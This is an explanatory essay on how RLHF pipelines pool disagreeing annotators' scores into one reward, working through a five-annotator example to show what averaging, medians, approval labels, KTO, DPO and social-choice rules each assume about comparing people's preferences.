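# The comparison between people assumed when annotator scores are averaged into one reward

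## Several people's scores and one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a large language model on people's judgments of its output. A model trained only to continue text will reproduce whatever its training text contained, including much that nobody wants from an assistant. Developers therefore ask people, known as annotators, how good the model's responses are. Further training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of responses that annotators judged good.

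Annotators disagree, but training needs a single reward for each response. When annotators have given numerical scores, the simplest way to get that reward is to take the mean, which counts one point from one annotator as equal to one point from any other. If the points measure how much a response benefits or pleases the people who gave them, averaging implies a judgment about welfare, that a one-point gain for one person exactly makes up for a one-point loss for another. Philosophers and economists call this rule the utilitarian sum, which ranks options by the total, or equivalently the mean, of what everyone gets from them. They have long disputed whether anyone can compare gains across people in the way the rule requires.

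### From judgments to a trained model

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the procedure into four steps. First, annotators judge responses. Second, the developer combines the judgments when several annotators have judged the same response. Third, the developer uses the combined judgments to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts one number for each response. Fourth, the developer trains the language model itself, called the policy at this stage, to produce responses for which the reward model predicts high numbers. Some related methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the judgments.

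Companies publish little about how they carry out the first two steps. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that describes practice as of 2026, no openly released model comes with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. The largest recent public datasets belong to the HelpSteer series from the chip maker NVIDIA. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them in detail. About 1,000 annotators in the United States scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with at least three annotators scoring each response. The NVIDIA team attached a layer that outputs five numbers to an existing language model, then trained the combined model to predict the scores. For one of their training runs, they calculated a single reward for each response by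 multiplying the predicted helpfulness by 0.65, correctness by 0.8 and coherence by 0.45, then adding the products.

A reward model is useful because the policy writes far more in training than people could ever read. The policy writes a response, the reward model returns a number, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy so that responses with high numbers become more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started as. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the outcome for an idealised case in which training reaches the exact optimum:

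new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The developer chooses β, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Because the reward is in an exponent, a modest difference in reward between two responses can shift a lot of probability from one to the other. Halpern and colleagues point out that errors in pooling judgments, even ones that look minor in the reward model, can grow at this step.

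### Scores and pairwise votes

Annotators give their judgments in two main formats, scores and pairwise votes. A score is one annotator's absolute rating of one response, such as 7 out of 10. A thumbs-up is also a score, on a scale with two values. In a pairwise vote, an annotator picks the better of two responses without indicating how much better it is.

Lambert reports that developers usually train on relative judgments, such as pairwise votes, and keep ratings as supplementary information. In an early Anthropic project, annotators could mark how much better one response was than the other on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each answer to a win or loss before training the reward model. Scores are still used, however. NVIDIA trained on them directly, and thumbs up or down is one of the most common ways to collect feedback from users of a released product.

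Two scores from one annotator imply a pairwise vote, since someone who gives 7 to one response and 6 to another presumably prefers the first. The scores can't be recovered from the vote, which doesn't show whether the gap was one point or six. But scores can lose information too. The follow-up paper *HelpSteer2-Preference* notes that two responses may both get a 3 for helpfulness even though one is preferable. Such ties are common on a short scale. When Wang and colleagues turned their scores into pairs for a different training method, they dropped every pair with equal helpfulness scores, which removed roughly three in ten of the training pairs.

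People also find scoring difficult. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026, written in 2022) reviews evidence that people are poor at absolute judgments and that their use of a rating scale drifts over time. But it takes more pairwise votes than scores to learn the same amount, and the votes can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

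### Utility, and comparing it between people

Economists and philosophers use the word utility for a number that represents how good an option is for one person, or how strongly that person favours it. Ordinal utilities represent only the order of the options, so 7, 6, 1 and 100, 99, 98 are equivalent. Cardinal utilities also represent the relative size of the gaps between options, so 7, 6, 1 means that the step down from the second option to the third is five times the step from the first to the second.

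Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show why the gaps matter with a choice between two models. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while Model B has better spelling and style on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is much better overall, which a count of wins can't show. They prove more generally that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can be relied on to find the most preferred model. They also doubt that ordinary rating scales supply the missing information, because a response rated 5 out of 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one rated 1 out of 5. They instead asked annotators how much they would pay for the better response.

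All of the trade-offs in that example lie within a single set of preferences, which Whitfill and Slocum take to be the developer's. They therefore set aside the problem of combining different people's preferences, which requires more than cardinal information about each person. Suppose there are two unlabelled thermometers, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit. On both, a rise from 10 to 20 is twice a rise from 10 to 15, but adding a rise on one to a fall on the other would be a mistake because their degrees differ in size. Comparing utilities between people means claiming to know how the sizes of their units compare, and so whether one person gains more than, less than or the same as another loses from a change. We can compare the thermometers' degrees by reading both in ice and in boiling water, but there is no equivalent for people that everyone accepts.

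Some economists concluded that numbers of this kind had no place in economics. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that early in the twentieth century, ordinalists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that people's choices are the only secure basis for claims about utility. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining rankings satisfies five conditions that each seem reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that many readers, most notably Amartya Sen, took the theorem to show that satisfactory social decisions need richer information than orderings. Lambert mentions that one can avoid such results by assuming that utility can be compared between people. A developer who averages annotators' scores makes this assumption, whether or not they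 have thought about it.

### Five annotators and three responses

Five annotators score three responses, P, Q and R, to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 10. Three of them give the same scores as each other, and so do the other two.

| Response | Three annotators give | Two annotators give | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Q | 6 | 9 | 7.2 |
| R | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |

The highest mean belongs to Q. Now treat the same scores as pairwise votes. Three of the five annotators prefer P to Q, and three of the five prefer P to R. Majority rule, which ranks one response above another when more annotators prefer it, therefore picks P. (All five prefer Q to R, so R is out of contention between the other two.)

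The two rules give different results because the annotators who prefer Q do so by larger margins. Three annotators prefer P by one point each, for a total of three points, and two prefer Q by seven points each, for a total of fourteen. Dividing the difference of eleven points by the five annotators gives the 2.2-point gap between the means. If the policy started out equally likely to give either response, and the developer set β to 1, the idealised formula would make Q about nine times as likely as P. A reward that followed the majority would make P the more likely response.

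The case for Q is that the three annotators who prefer P still give Q a 6, while the two who prefer Q give P only a 2, so choosing Q is slightly worse for three people and much better for two. This assumes that a point means the same amount from every annotator. The two who prefer Q may spread their scores widely, so that a gap of seven is a mild preference for them. If one of their points were worth less than 3/14 (a little over a fifth) of a point from the other three, P would have the larger total. The fifteen scores don't show how much one annotator's point is worth relative to another's, and averaging treats them as equal.

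Averaging lets two strong preferences outweigh three weak ones, which is right only if different people's points measure the same thing. Majority rule doesn't require this comparison because it gives each annotator one vote, however strong their preference. But it would pick P even if the two annotators found P unbearable and the three could barely tell P from Q.

### An estimate of a fact, or a report of what someone wants

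How serious the question is depends on what the scores measure. Suppose the prompt asks for the safe dose of a common medicine, and the instructions tell annotators to rate accuracy. Each score is then an estimate of something that is the same for everyone. If two annotators give P a 2 and three give it a 7, at least some of them are wrong about P, and their disagreement is noise. When their errors are independent and do not all lean the same way, averaging cancels part of them, and more annotators bring the mean closer to the truth. Annotators may still spread their scores across the scale differently, which will distort the mean, but this is an ordinary measurement error, and correcting it doesn't sacrifice anyone's interests.

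Suppose instead that the prompt asks for comments on a first short story, that P is blunt and Q is gentle, and that annotators rate how much they would like to receive each response. Three annotators slightly prefer the blunt response and two dislike it a good deal. All five can be right, because P has no true score for the mean to approach. Adding annotators would give a more exact estimate of how many people feel each way, but it would not remove the conflict, because a single reward that favours either response gives some people less of what they want. The disagreement is a conflict of interests, and any rule for pooling the scores determines how those interests are weighed against each other.

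Standard practice leans towards the first view. Halpern and colleagues observe that the usual methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting judgments as noisy observations of one underlying truth. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), Dai and Fleisig divided learning from human judgments into two problems: extending the judgments to new responses and combining the judgments of people who disagree. They found that research had dealt almost exclusively with the first problem. By 2026 there was enough work on the second for Halpern and colleagues to survey it.

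The way a team handles disagreement before averaging scores can change the result. To get consistent data, Wang and colleagues had two more annotators score a response when the first three were far apart on helpfulness, then kept only the three sets of scores that agreed best. Their vendor removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others. Finally, the team discarded samples whose remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points. Altogether, these steps removed about half of all annotations. In the example above, keeping only the three closest annotators would retain the three who each gave 7, 6 and 1 and drop the two who each gave 2, 9 and 3. The means would become 7, 6 and 1, and P would win.

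This filtering is a defensible way to clean judgments of accuracy, although a majority can be mistaken. Much of HelpSteer2 probably consists of such judgments, since helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943 in the final dataset, though the filtering may have raised that figure. When scores report what people want, the same filtering deletes one side of a conflict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may differ because of subjectivity or individual preference as well as misunderstanding, and they chose the 2-point limit as a compromise.

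Coyne makes a related distinction between three roles that annotators can have. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have authority, as representatives of a wider population, to settle how the system should behave. Coyne argues that high agreement between annotators is a sensible test of quality when they are all aiming at one standard, set by either the designers or the facts. When they represent a population with varied views, or have authority of their own, there is no reason to expect much agreement, so the test is unsuitable. These categories only partly match the two readings of a score, because a report of what someone wants can be evidence about a population and also a claim on the outcome.

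The wording of the annotators' task is often the best clue to which reading applies. Coyne contrasts asking annotators whether an output is true, given what they know, with asking whether the system should be able to produce it at all. Many instructions fall between the two. An annotator who gives P a 2 for helpfulness may have spotted an error, disliked the tone, or both, and the score alone doesn't show which. Coyne's main recommendation is to split annotation into separate dimensions and choose how to pool each one, so that accuracy scores and tone scores need not be averaged in the same way.

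## What each training objective does with the scores

Before choosing how to pool each dimension, a developer needs to know which rule the pipeline already applies. The code may have no step called pooling, because the rule often follows from the loss function, the formula that measures how far a model's predictions are from its training labels. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total loss. When annotators give the same response different scores, no single prediction can match them all, and the loss function determines which prediction is best.

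### Squared error and absolute error

Suppose the reward model predicts a number r for a response that n annotators scored s₁ to sₙ. Under squared error, the total loss is

(s₁ − r)² + (s₂ − r)² + … + (sₙ − r)²

The slope of the squared-error loss with respect to the reward r is −2 times the sum of the differences between the scores and r. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, so the differences must sum to zero, which happens only when r is the mean score. In the five-annotator example, P received 7, 7, 7, 2 and 2. The total loss for P is 30 at r = 5, the mean, and 50 at r = 7.

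Under absolute error, the total loss is

|s₁ − r| + |s₂ − r| + … + |sₙ − r|

Raising r slightly moves it closer to every score above it and further from every score below it, by the same amount each time. This lowers the loss as long as more scores lie above r than below it, so the best prediction is the median, the middle score. The medians are 7 for P, 6 for Q and 1 for R, so P now ranks first, although Q has the higher mean.

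The winner changes because squared error gives annotators more influence the further their scores are from the prediction, while absolute error gives every annotator the same influence. Three of the five annotators give identical scores, so the median equals theirs. The other two, who dislike P, could lower their scores for P to 1 and raise their scores for Q to 10 without changing either median.

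The median can favor a different response than a majority vote would. Suppose three annotators score responses X and Y. The first gives them 10 and 9, the second 2 and 1, and the third 3 and 8. Two of the three prefer X, but the median is 3 for X and 8 for Y. The median ignores how far the extreme scores are from the middle, but it still compares different people's scores on one scale.

A loss function can pool scores for the same response only if it receives them separately. If the developer averages the five scores for P before training, the model is trained on a single label of 5, and squared and absolute error both lead it to predict 5. Pooling can also happen across similar responses, even when each has only one score. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in NVIDIA's series, about 200 annotators produced 37,120 scored samples, and Wang and colleagues report that only one annotator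 scored each response. A reward model receives no information about who gave a score, and it makes similar predictions for similar responses. Squared-error training on such data therefore pulls the prediction for each response towards the mean of the scores that different people gave to similar responses.

### Annotators who give more labels

The total loss is a sum over labels, so annotators who give more labels have more influence on the reward. If each of the three annotators who prefer P gives five labels per response, and each of the other two gives one, there are seventeen labels for each response. Although the annotators' scores haven't changed, the mean for P becomes (15 × 7 + 2 × 2) / 17 = 6.41 and the mean for Q becomes (15 × 6 + 2 × 9) / 17 = 6.35, so P wins.

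Each extra set of labels from the three adds three points to P's total, while the other two contribute a fixed fourteen points to Q's. P's total is higher once each of the three gives more than 14/3 labels, or about 4.7, for every one from each of the other two. Collecting five labels from someone instead of one has the same effect on the comparison as multiplying their points by five.

Wang and colleagues found in HelpSteer2 that the same annotators rarely worked on the same set of samples. The mean score for a response therefore reflects the few people who happened to receive it, and people who scored more responses have more influence over the reward model as a whole. Scoring five similar responses has much the same effect on the model as scoring one response five times. A developer who wants each person to count equally can divide the weight of each label by the number of labels its annotator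 gave. This requires a record of who gave each label, and it makes the reward noisier because it gives more weight to labels from people who gave only a few.

### Thumbs up and the threshold for approval

With approval labels, such as thumbs up or down, the model usually predicts a probability of approval, and the usual loss is cross-entropy. If a share a of annotators approves of a response and the model predicts r, the average loss is

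−a log r − (1 − a) log(1 − r)

The slope is zero when a/r = (1 − a)/(1 − r), so the best prediction is r = a. The reward model learns the share of people who approve. (Squared error on labels of 0 and 1 gives the same answer, since the mean of such labels is the share of ones.)

That share depends on how good a response must be before someone approves of it. Suppose all five annotators feel as their scores indicate and share one threshold:

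| Everyone approves at | Approve of P | Approve of Q | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 or 6 and above | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Q |
| 7 and above | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | P |
| 8 or 9 and above | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Q |

At a threshold of 2 everyone approves of both responses, and at 10 nobody approves of either. On a scale from 1 to 10, the mean score equals 1 plus the sum of the approval shares at the nine thresholds from 2 to 10. For Q that is 1 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 7.2. Averaging scores therefore counts approval at every threshold, whereas a thumbs-up records it at only one.

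Annotators may also have different approval thresholds. Suppose the three who prefer P approve only of responses they score 7 or higher, while the other two approve of anything they score 2 or higher. Then all five approve of P and only two approve of Q. The two lenient annotators strongly prefer Q, but because they approve of both responses, their labels don't favor either one. A strict annotator who rejects both has no influence on the comparison either. Using approvals instead of scores therefore replaces an assumption about how the size of a point compares between people with one about how their thresholds compare, and the labels don't show where those thresholds are.

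Turning approvals into pairs doesn't remove the assumption. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark 250,000 generated videos as pass or fail, then paired passes with fails, including videos made from different prompts. They trained the reward model to rank the pass higher in each pair, on the grounds that every pass is better than every fail. If a developer pairs such labels at random, the odds that a video with pass rate a is the pass and one with pass rate b is the fail, rather than the reverse, are a(1 − b) to b(1 − a). Bradley-Terry, the standard loss for pairs, then gives the first video a reward of log(a/(1 − a)), plus a constant that is the same for every video. These rewards rank videos in the same order as their pass rates but stretch the gaps near 0 and 1. Lian and colleagues also added pairs of two passes, labelled as ties, to bring the rewards of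 passing videos closer together.

Higher agreement between annotators was a good reason to prefer pass-or-fail labels. When five annotators labelled a subset both ways, raw agreement was 77% on single videos and 55% on pairwise comparisons. But the annotators were checking for faults such as deformed bodies and implausible physics, where written criteria can give people a common threshold, so the result is weaker evidence about matters of taste.

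### KTO, and one value function for everyone

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains the policy directly on good and bad labels, without a reward model and without needing two responses to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. The method assigns each response an implied reward, which measures how much more likely the response has become since training began:

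r = log(current probability / reference probability)

Here the reference probability comes from the model before this stage of training. The value of a labelled response is then

- λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if the label is good
- λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the label is bad

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. The reference point z₀ is the average implied reward of the policy's own responses. The weight λ_D controls how much good labels count, λ_U controls how much bad labels count, and β controls how quickly the curve flattens. The loss is the average, over all labels, of each label's weight minus its value.

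Nothing in these formulas varies with the annotator. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with money, the median loss coefficient was 2.25, so losses weighed a little over twice as much as gains, but the shape of the curve differed between individuals. KTO uses one curve for everyone, and in practice it estimates one reference point for each small batch of examples. A "good" label has the same effect whether the annotator was delighted with the response or thought it barely acceptable. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that a function fitted to gambles almost certainly doesn't describe how people judge text, and leave open how to find the best loss for each individual.

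The formulas also show how KTO pools conflicting labels. If a share a of the labels on a response is good, and both weights are 1, the average loss is

a + (1 − 2a) × σ(β(r − z₀))

When a is above one half, raising r lowers the loss, and when a is below one half, lowering r lowers it. KTO therefore makes a response more likely if most of its labels are good and less likely if most are bad, with a push proportional to the size of the majority. If everyone approves of responses they score 6 or higher, training pushes both P and Q up, but the push on Q is five times as strong at the same point on the curve. If the threshold is 7, training pushes P up and Q down.

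Unequal weights move the tipping point from one half to λ_U/(λ_U + λ_D). Based on experiments on benchmark performance, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend unequal weights when a dataset has many more labels of one kind. For one good label to every ten bad ones, they suggest λ_U = 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. The tipping point then falls to between 1/11 and 1/16, so training raises the probability of a response that only one annotator in ten approves of.

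When the data are scores, the paper suggests setting a threshold between good and bad and giving more weight to scores of high magnitude. The weighting would restore some of the information that a plain thumbs-up leaves out, but it would also bring back the assumption that an extreme score means the same thing from everyone.

### Contradictory preferences under KTO and DPO

Theorem 4.3 in the KTO paper compares the method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairwise votes, again without a separate reward model. Imagine a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. A share p of the votes, more than half, prefers A, and the rest prefer B. The policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

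π(A)/π(B) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) × π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)

where π is the policy's probability after training and π_ref the reference probability. In this formula a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, the reverse of its role in the idealised formula in the previous section. The minority's response B remains the more likely one whenever

p^(1/β) × π_ref(A) < (1 − p)^(1/β) × π_ref(B)

If p = 0.6, β = 1, and the reference probabilities are 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, the left side is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the right side is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the condition holds. DPO raises the probability of A, the majority's response, from 0.3 to 0.18/0.46, or about 0.39, but B remains more likely at about 0.61.

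B's lead comes from the reference model, not from the strength of the minority's preference, which the votes don't record. If the reference probabilities were swapped, the same votes would reduce B from 0.3 to about 0.22. B would also rarely keep its lead at ordinary settings. Ethayarajh and colleagues used β = 0.1 for DPO in most of their experiments. At that value, a 60% majority multiplies the odds of A by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which would raise A from 0.3 to about 0.96. B would stay ahead only if the reference model already gave it a probability above 0.98.

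The second half of the theorem covers KTO, which splits each vote into a good label for the preferred response and a bad label for the other. In the example, 60% of A's labels are good and 40% of B's are. With equal weights, every update raises the ratio of A's probability to B's, whatever the reference model. The theorem gives the direction of the update but not where training ends. Still, the update doesn't reverse at any value of that ratio, whereas DPO has an optimum that depends on the size of the majority.

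Ethayarajh and colleagues regard this as an advantage for KTO when feedback is noisy, and they are right if the 40% are mistakes. In their impact statement they also consider the case where the 40% are not mistakes. KTO with equal weights settles contradictions in favour of the majority, which they say conflicts with many theories of fairness, including John Rawls's, which gives priority to the worst off. Their experiments don't show which case holds. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and human judges preferred its output to a reference answer 73% of the time, against 62% for DPO. Those results are averages over prompts and judges, so they don't show how people in the minority on a given prompt fared.

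### How published datasets pool their annotators

Published rating datasets tend to combine averaging with rules that remove disagreement first. *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes these rules most fully. Annotators compared two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. For each pair, the team kept the three most similar answers, as for HelpSteer2, then averaged them and rounded the average to a whole number. They dropped pairs whose three answers spanned more than 2 points, and then pairs whose average rounded to 0.

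Three answers that don't all favour the same response can stay within 2 points only if each is −1 or 1. Their average is then −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to 0, so the team drops the pair. In every remaining pair, the annotators whose answers were kept all preferred the same response and differed at most about how much better it was, so averaging their scores never offsets one person's gain against another's loss.

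The paper reports that these steps raised Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, from 0.489 to 0.878. Discarding answers that disagree will raise any measure of agreement, so the increase can't show whether the discarded answers were errors. For HelpSteer2, similar steps raised κ for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.791, although part of that gain came from clearer instructions. HelpSteer2 allows annotators' scores for a response to differ by up to 2 points, so small disagreements can remain, and averaging resolves them.

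The most successful version of Bradley-Terry training in *HelpSteer2-Preference* accounts for strength of preference by multiplying the loss for each pair by the size of its average score, from 1 to 3. The paper compares this to showing the model the stronger pairs more often, so one "much better" counts as much as three cases of "slightly better". *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses the same scaled loss for its conventional reward models.

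With the same prompts and responses, the choice of objective made little difference to benchmark results. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, regression on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%, scaled Bradley-Terry 92.7% and ordinary Bradley-Terry 91.5%. Each RewardBench task has one designated right answer, so objectives with similar results there could still treat disagreement between people very differently.

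Other projects handle outliers differently, which can change the winner. For *Z-Reward*, a reward model for generated images, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) dropped the highest and lowest scores for each image in their test set before combining the rest. Applied to the five annotators, this trimmed mean gives P 5.33 and Q 7, so Q wins. Keeping the three closest scores, as Wang and colleagues did, makes P win, because this method can remove both scores from the same end instead of one from each.

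*Z-Reward* also mixes two rules in its training objective. One gives more reward to predictions with a smaller absolute distance from the annotator's score, which favours the median. The other uses cross-entropy to fit the probability of each possible score, and the model outputs the mean score under those probabilities. Training images usually have only one score each, so any conflict between the rules arises across similar images and is not visible in the data.

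Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, collected two scores from 1 to 5 for each response in a Korean test set for automated judges. They averaged scores that were at most 1 point apart (about 84% of pairs) and excluded the other responses. If the two annotators came from opposite sides of the five-person example, this rule would exclude P, Q and R. It avoids a trade-off between people by leaving out responses on which they disagree by more than 1 point.

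Rescaling the reward after pooling does not affect these choices. In one training run, Wang and colleagues subtracted the mean reward and divided by its standard deviation. That changes how strongly the reward affects training, but it treats all annotators' scores as one quantity. By contrast, rescaling each person's scores before pooling can change which response gets the highest reward.

### Estimating a population's view from a few people

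All of these rules use scores from the few people who rated a response, although the developer may care about a much larger population. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) examines how well a small group can represent a large one. Thirty-nine crowdworkers in Thailand each answered the same 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. The researchers used answers from up to twenty of them to predict how the answers of the other nineteen were distributed.

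The simpler of the two methods blended the distribution of answers in the small group with the average distribution over all questions. The other trained a neural network to predict the larger group's distribution from the individual answers. With 5-point answers, the network needed about 44% fewer people than the simpler method to be equally accurate, roughly ten instead of eighteen. With 11-point answers it needed 54% fewer, but with yes-or-no answers it needed seventeen people instead of eighteen.

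Kagrecha and colleagues attribute the difference to information that the simple method discards. To estimate the share of people at or below a given score, that method uses only which side of the score each answer falls on. Unless the answers are yes-or-no, the network can also use how far each one is from the score. For instance, if an annotator is usually harsh, a mildly negative answer from them suggests that others will be positive.

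They argue that ordinary RLHF wastes the same information. In the major open projects they reviewed, annotators compared responses on graded scales, but the developers reduced the answers to two or three categories, then trained a reward model as though it were averaging them. When they measured error in ways closer to that kind of training, the network's saving on 5-point answers fell to 29%. Including its training data, they estimate that the network would need 160,000 scores for a job that takes the simple method 200,000.

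The saving may be smaller in practice. The network learned the habits of a fixed panel whose members answered every question, whereas HelpSteer2's annotators rarely scored the same samples. Kagrecha and colleagues expect that missing answers would require a modified network and perhaps more training data. They also produced the 5-point and yes-or-no answers by grouping the 11-point ones, and people given only two options might have answered differently.

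The network predicts a whole distribution of scores. Even if its estimate of the population improves, the developer must still choose how to reduce that distribution to one reward, for example by taking the mean or the median.

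## What a sum assumes about the people who gave the scores

Whether it is reasonable to average several people's scores into one reward depends on how their scores relate to each other. In 1970 Amartya Sen introduced a way to find out what a pooling rule assumes about this relation. One rescales people's utilities, applies the rule again, and checks whether the ranking of the options has changed. If it has, the rule depends on information that the rescaling altered, and anyone who uses the rule needs to have that information.

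d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, review the work that grew out of this idea. It starts from a table with a number for each person and each option, and a rule that turns any such table into a ranking. Two tables can carry the same usable information even though their numbers differ. Suppose an analyst knows that everyone's numbers have the same size of unit, but not where each person's zero is. Adding 3 to all of Ann's numbers then changes nothing the analyst knows. If Ann gained twice as much from some change as Ben lost, that is still true after the shift, but a claim that Ann is better off than Ben may not be. A rule suited to what this analyst knows must give the same ranking before and after.

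### Why offsets cancel and slopes don't

Write sᵢ(Q) for annotator i's score for Q. The utilitarian sum ranks Q above P when the gaps sᵢ(Q) − sᵢ(P), added over all annotators, come to more than zero. Now give each annotator a separate offset oᵢ and give everyone the same positive slope b, so that a score of s becomes oᵢ + b × s. Annotator i's gap becomes

[oᵢ + b × sᵢ(Q)] − [oᵢ + b × sᵢ(P)] = b × [sᵢ(Q) − sᵢ(P)]

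The offset cancels, so the total of the gaps is b times what it was. Because b is positive, the total keeps its sign and the ranking stays the same.

If each annotator has a separate slope bᵢ instead, each gap is multiplied by a different number before the gaps are added. Whenever one annotator prefers Q and another prefers P, either one's preference decides the result if that annotator's slope is large enough. The sum therefore requires unit comparability, the assumption that a gain of one point means the same amount for every person, but not level comparability, the assumption that the same score means the same absolute standing for every person.

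In the five-annotator example, adding 3 points to every score from the three who prefer P raises all the means by 1.8 and leaves Q 2.2 points ahead. Multiplying the other two annotators' scores by a slope a multiplies their 14-point gap but not the other three's 3-point gap, so Q's lead in the total becomes

14a − 3

Q's lead disappears when the slope a falls to 3/14, or about 0.214. A slope of 0.2 and an offset of 5 keep the numbers on the original scale and change the two annotators' scores for P, Q and R from 2, 9 and 3 to 5.4, 6.8 and 5.6. The mean is then 6.36 for P and 6.32 for Q, so P wins, although each annotator ranks the responses in the same order as before.

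Slopes matter only where people disagree. All five annotators prefer Q to R, so no choice of slopes can put R first. Even if all five slopes differ, Q still wins as long as no annotator's point is worth 14/3 (about 4.7) times as much as another's. A developer can work out this tolerance for any two responses by dividing the total score gap among annotators who prefer the winner by the total gap among those who prefer the loser. A ratio close to 1 means a small difference in how people use the scale could reverse the result.

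The sum also depends on the size of the steps between scores, even when everyone uses the same scale. Suppose every annotator's scores of 7 or more went up by 12 points. The order of any two scores would stay the same, whether they came from one annotator or two. But P's total would now be 61 and Q's would be 60. Approval at a threshold of 7 is an extreme case of the same kind of change, since it keeps the step from 6 to 7 and reduces all the others to zero.

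### When annotators score different responses

The proof assumes that each annotator scores both responses. Dai and Fleisig point out that this is usual in voting theory but not in RLHF, where each annotator sees a small subset of the responses and only a few annotators see any given response. They are describing pairwise votes, in which an offset still cancels because one person judges both responses in a pair, but it may not cancel when people score single responses.

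Suppose every annotator thinks response X is one point better than response Y. Lenient annotators give X a 9 and Y an 8, while harsh ones give X a 5 and Y a 4. If one of each kind scores both responses, the means are 7 for X and 6 for Y. But if two harsh annotators and one lenient one score X, while two lenient annotators and one harsh one score Y, the means are 6.33 for X and 6.67 for Y. Y now gets the higher reward, although all six annotators would have preferred X.

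When annotators agree about quality, as here, the difference between the means has two parts:

difference in quality + (average offset of X's annotators − average offset of Y's annotators)

Averaging incomplete ratings therefore requires level comparability as well, or some reason to expect the offsets to balance.

Random assignment is one such reason, though a weak one when few people score each response. If half of a large pool is lenient, and the developer draws three people at random for each response, Y gets the higher mean 22 times in 64, or about 34% of the time. With thirty people per response, this falls to about 3%. Training a reward model on many similar responses also averages out these random errors, but not errors caused by a pattern in who scores which responses. If one company's annotators score an old model's responses and another company's score a new model's, any difference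 in leniency will look like a difference between the models, and collecting more scores from the same two companies won't help.

Having the same people score every response to a prompt removes most of the problem. Training compares responses to the same prompt, and in the idealised formula, adding a constant to all of their rewards doesn't change any probability. But the reward model learns from all prompts together, so if the harsh annotators happen to score the prompts that call for long answers, it may learn to predict lower rewards for longer answers. Differences can also be lost at the ends of the scale. If a lenient annotator adds 3 points to every score and the scale stops at 10, two responses that would otherwise get a 7 and a 10 both get a 10.

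### What other rules require

Maximin ranks each response by the lowest score anyone gives it. The lowest score is 2 for P and 6 for Q, so Q wins. Maximin compares levels, so offsets matter. If the two annotators who prefer Q had scored everything 5 points higher, the lowest score would be 7 for P and 6 for Q, and P would win. But stretching the scale unevenly has no effect if the stretch is the same for everyone, because the lowest score stays the lowest.

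Nash welfare multiplies people's gains over a benchmark, an outcome that everyone likes less than the options under comparison. With a benchmark of 0 for all five annotators, P gets 7³ × 2² = 1,372 and Q gets 6³ × 9² = 17,496. Multiplying the two dissenting annotators' scores by a positive constant a scales both products by a², so the ranking can't change. Ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the sum of the logarithms, where a adds the same amount to both options' totals.

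The result depends instead on the benchmark. If the benchmark were worth 5.5 to each of the three annotators who prefer P, and still 0 to the other two, each of the three would gain 1.5 from P and 0.5 from Q. The products would be 13.5 for P and about 10.1 for Q, so P would win.

Majority rule and the Borda count use only the order of each person's scores. The Borda count ranks a response by how many times an annotator prefers it to another candidate. The five annotators prefer Q seven times, P six times and R twice, so Q wins under Borda.

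| Rule | Winner | Can separate offsets change the ranking? | Can separate slopes? | Can one uneven stretch for everyone? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Q | No | Yes | Yes | A point is worth the same from everyone |
| Lowest score (maximin) | Q | Yes | Yes | No | A given score means the same standing for everyone |
| Product (Nash welfare) | Q, with a benchmark of 0 | No, if the benchmark shifts with the scores | No | Yes | Cardinal scores and a benchmark for each person |
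| Majority rule | P | No | No | No | Each person's order of the two responses |
| Borda count | Q | No | No | No | Each person's order of all the candidates |

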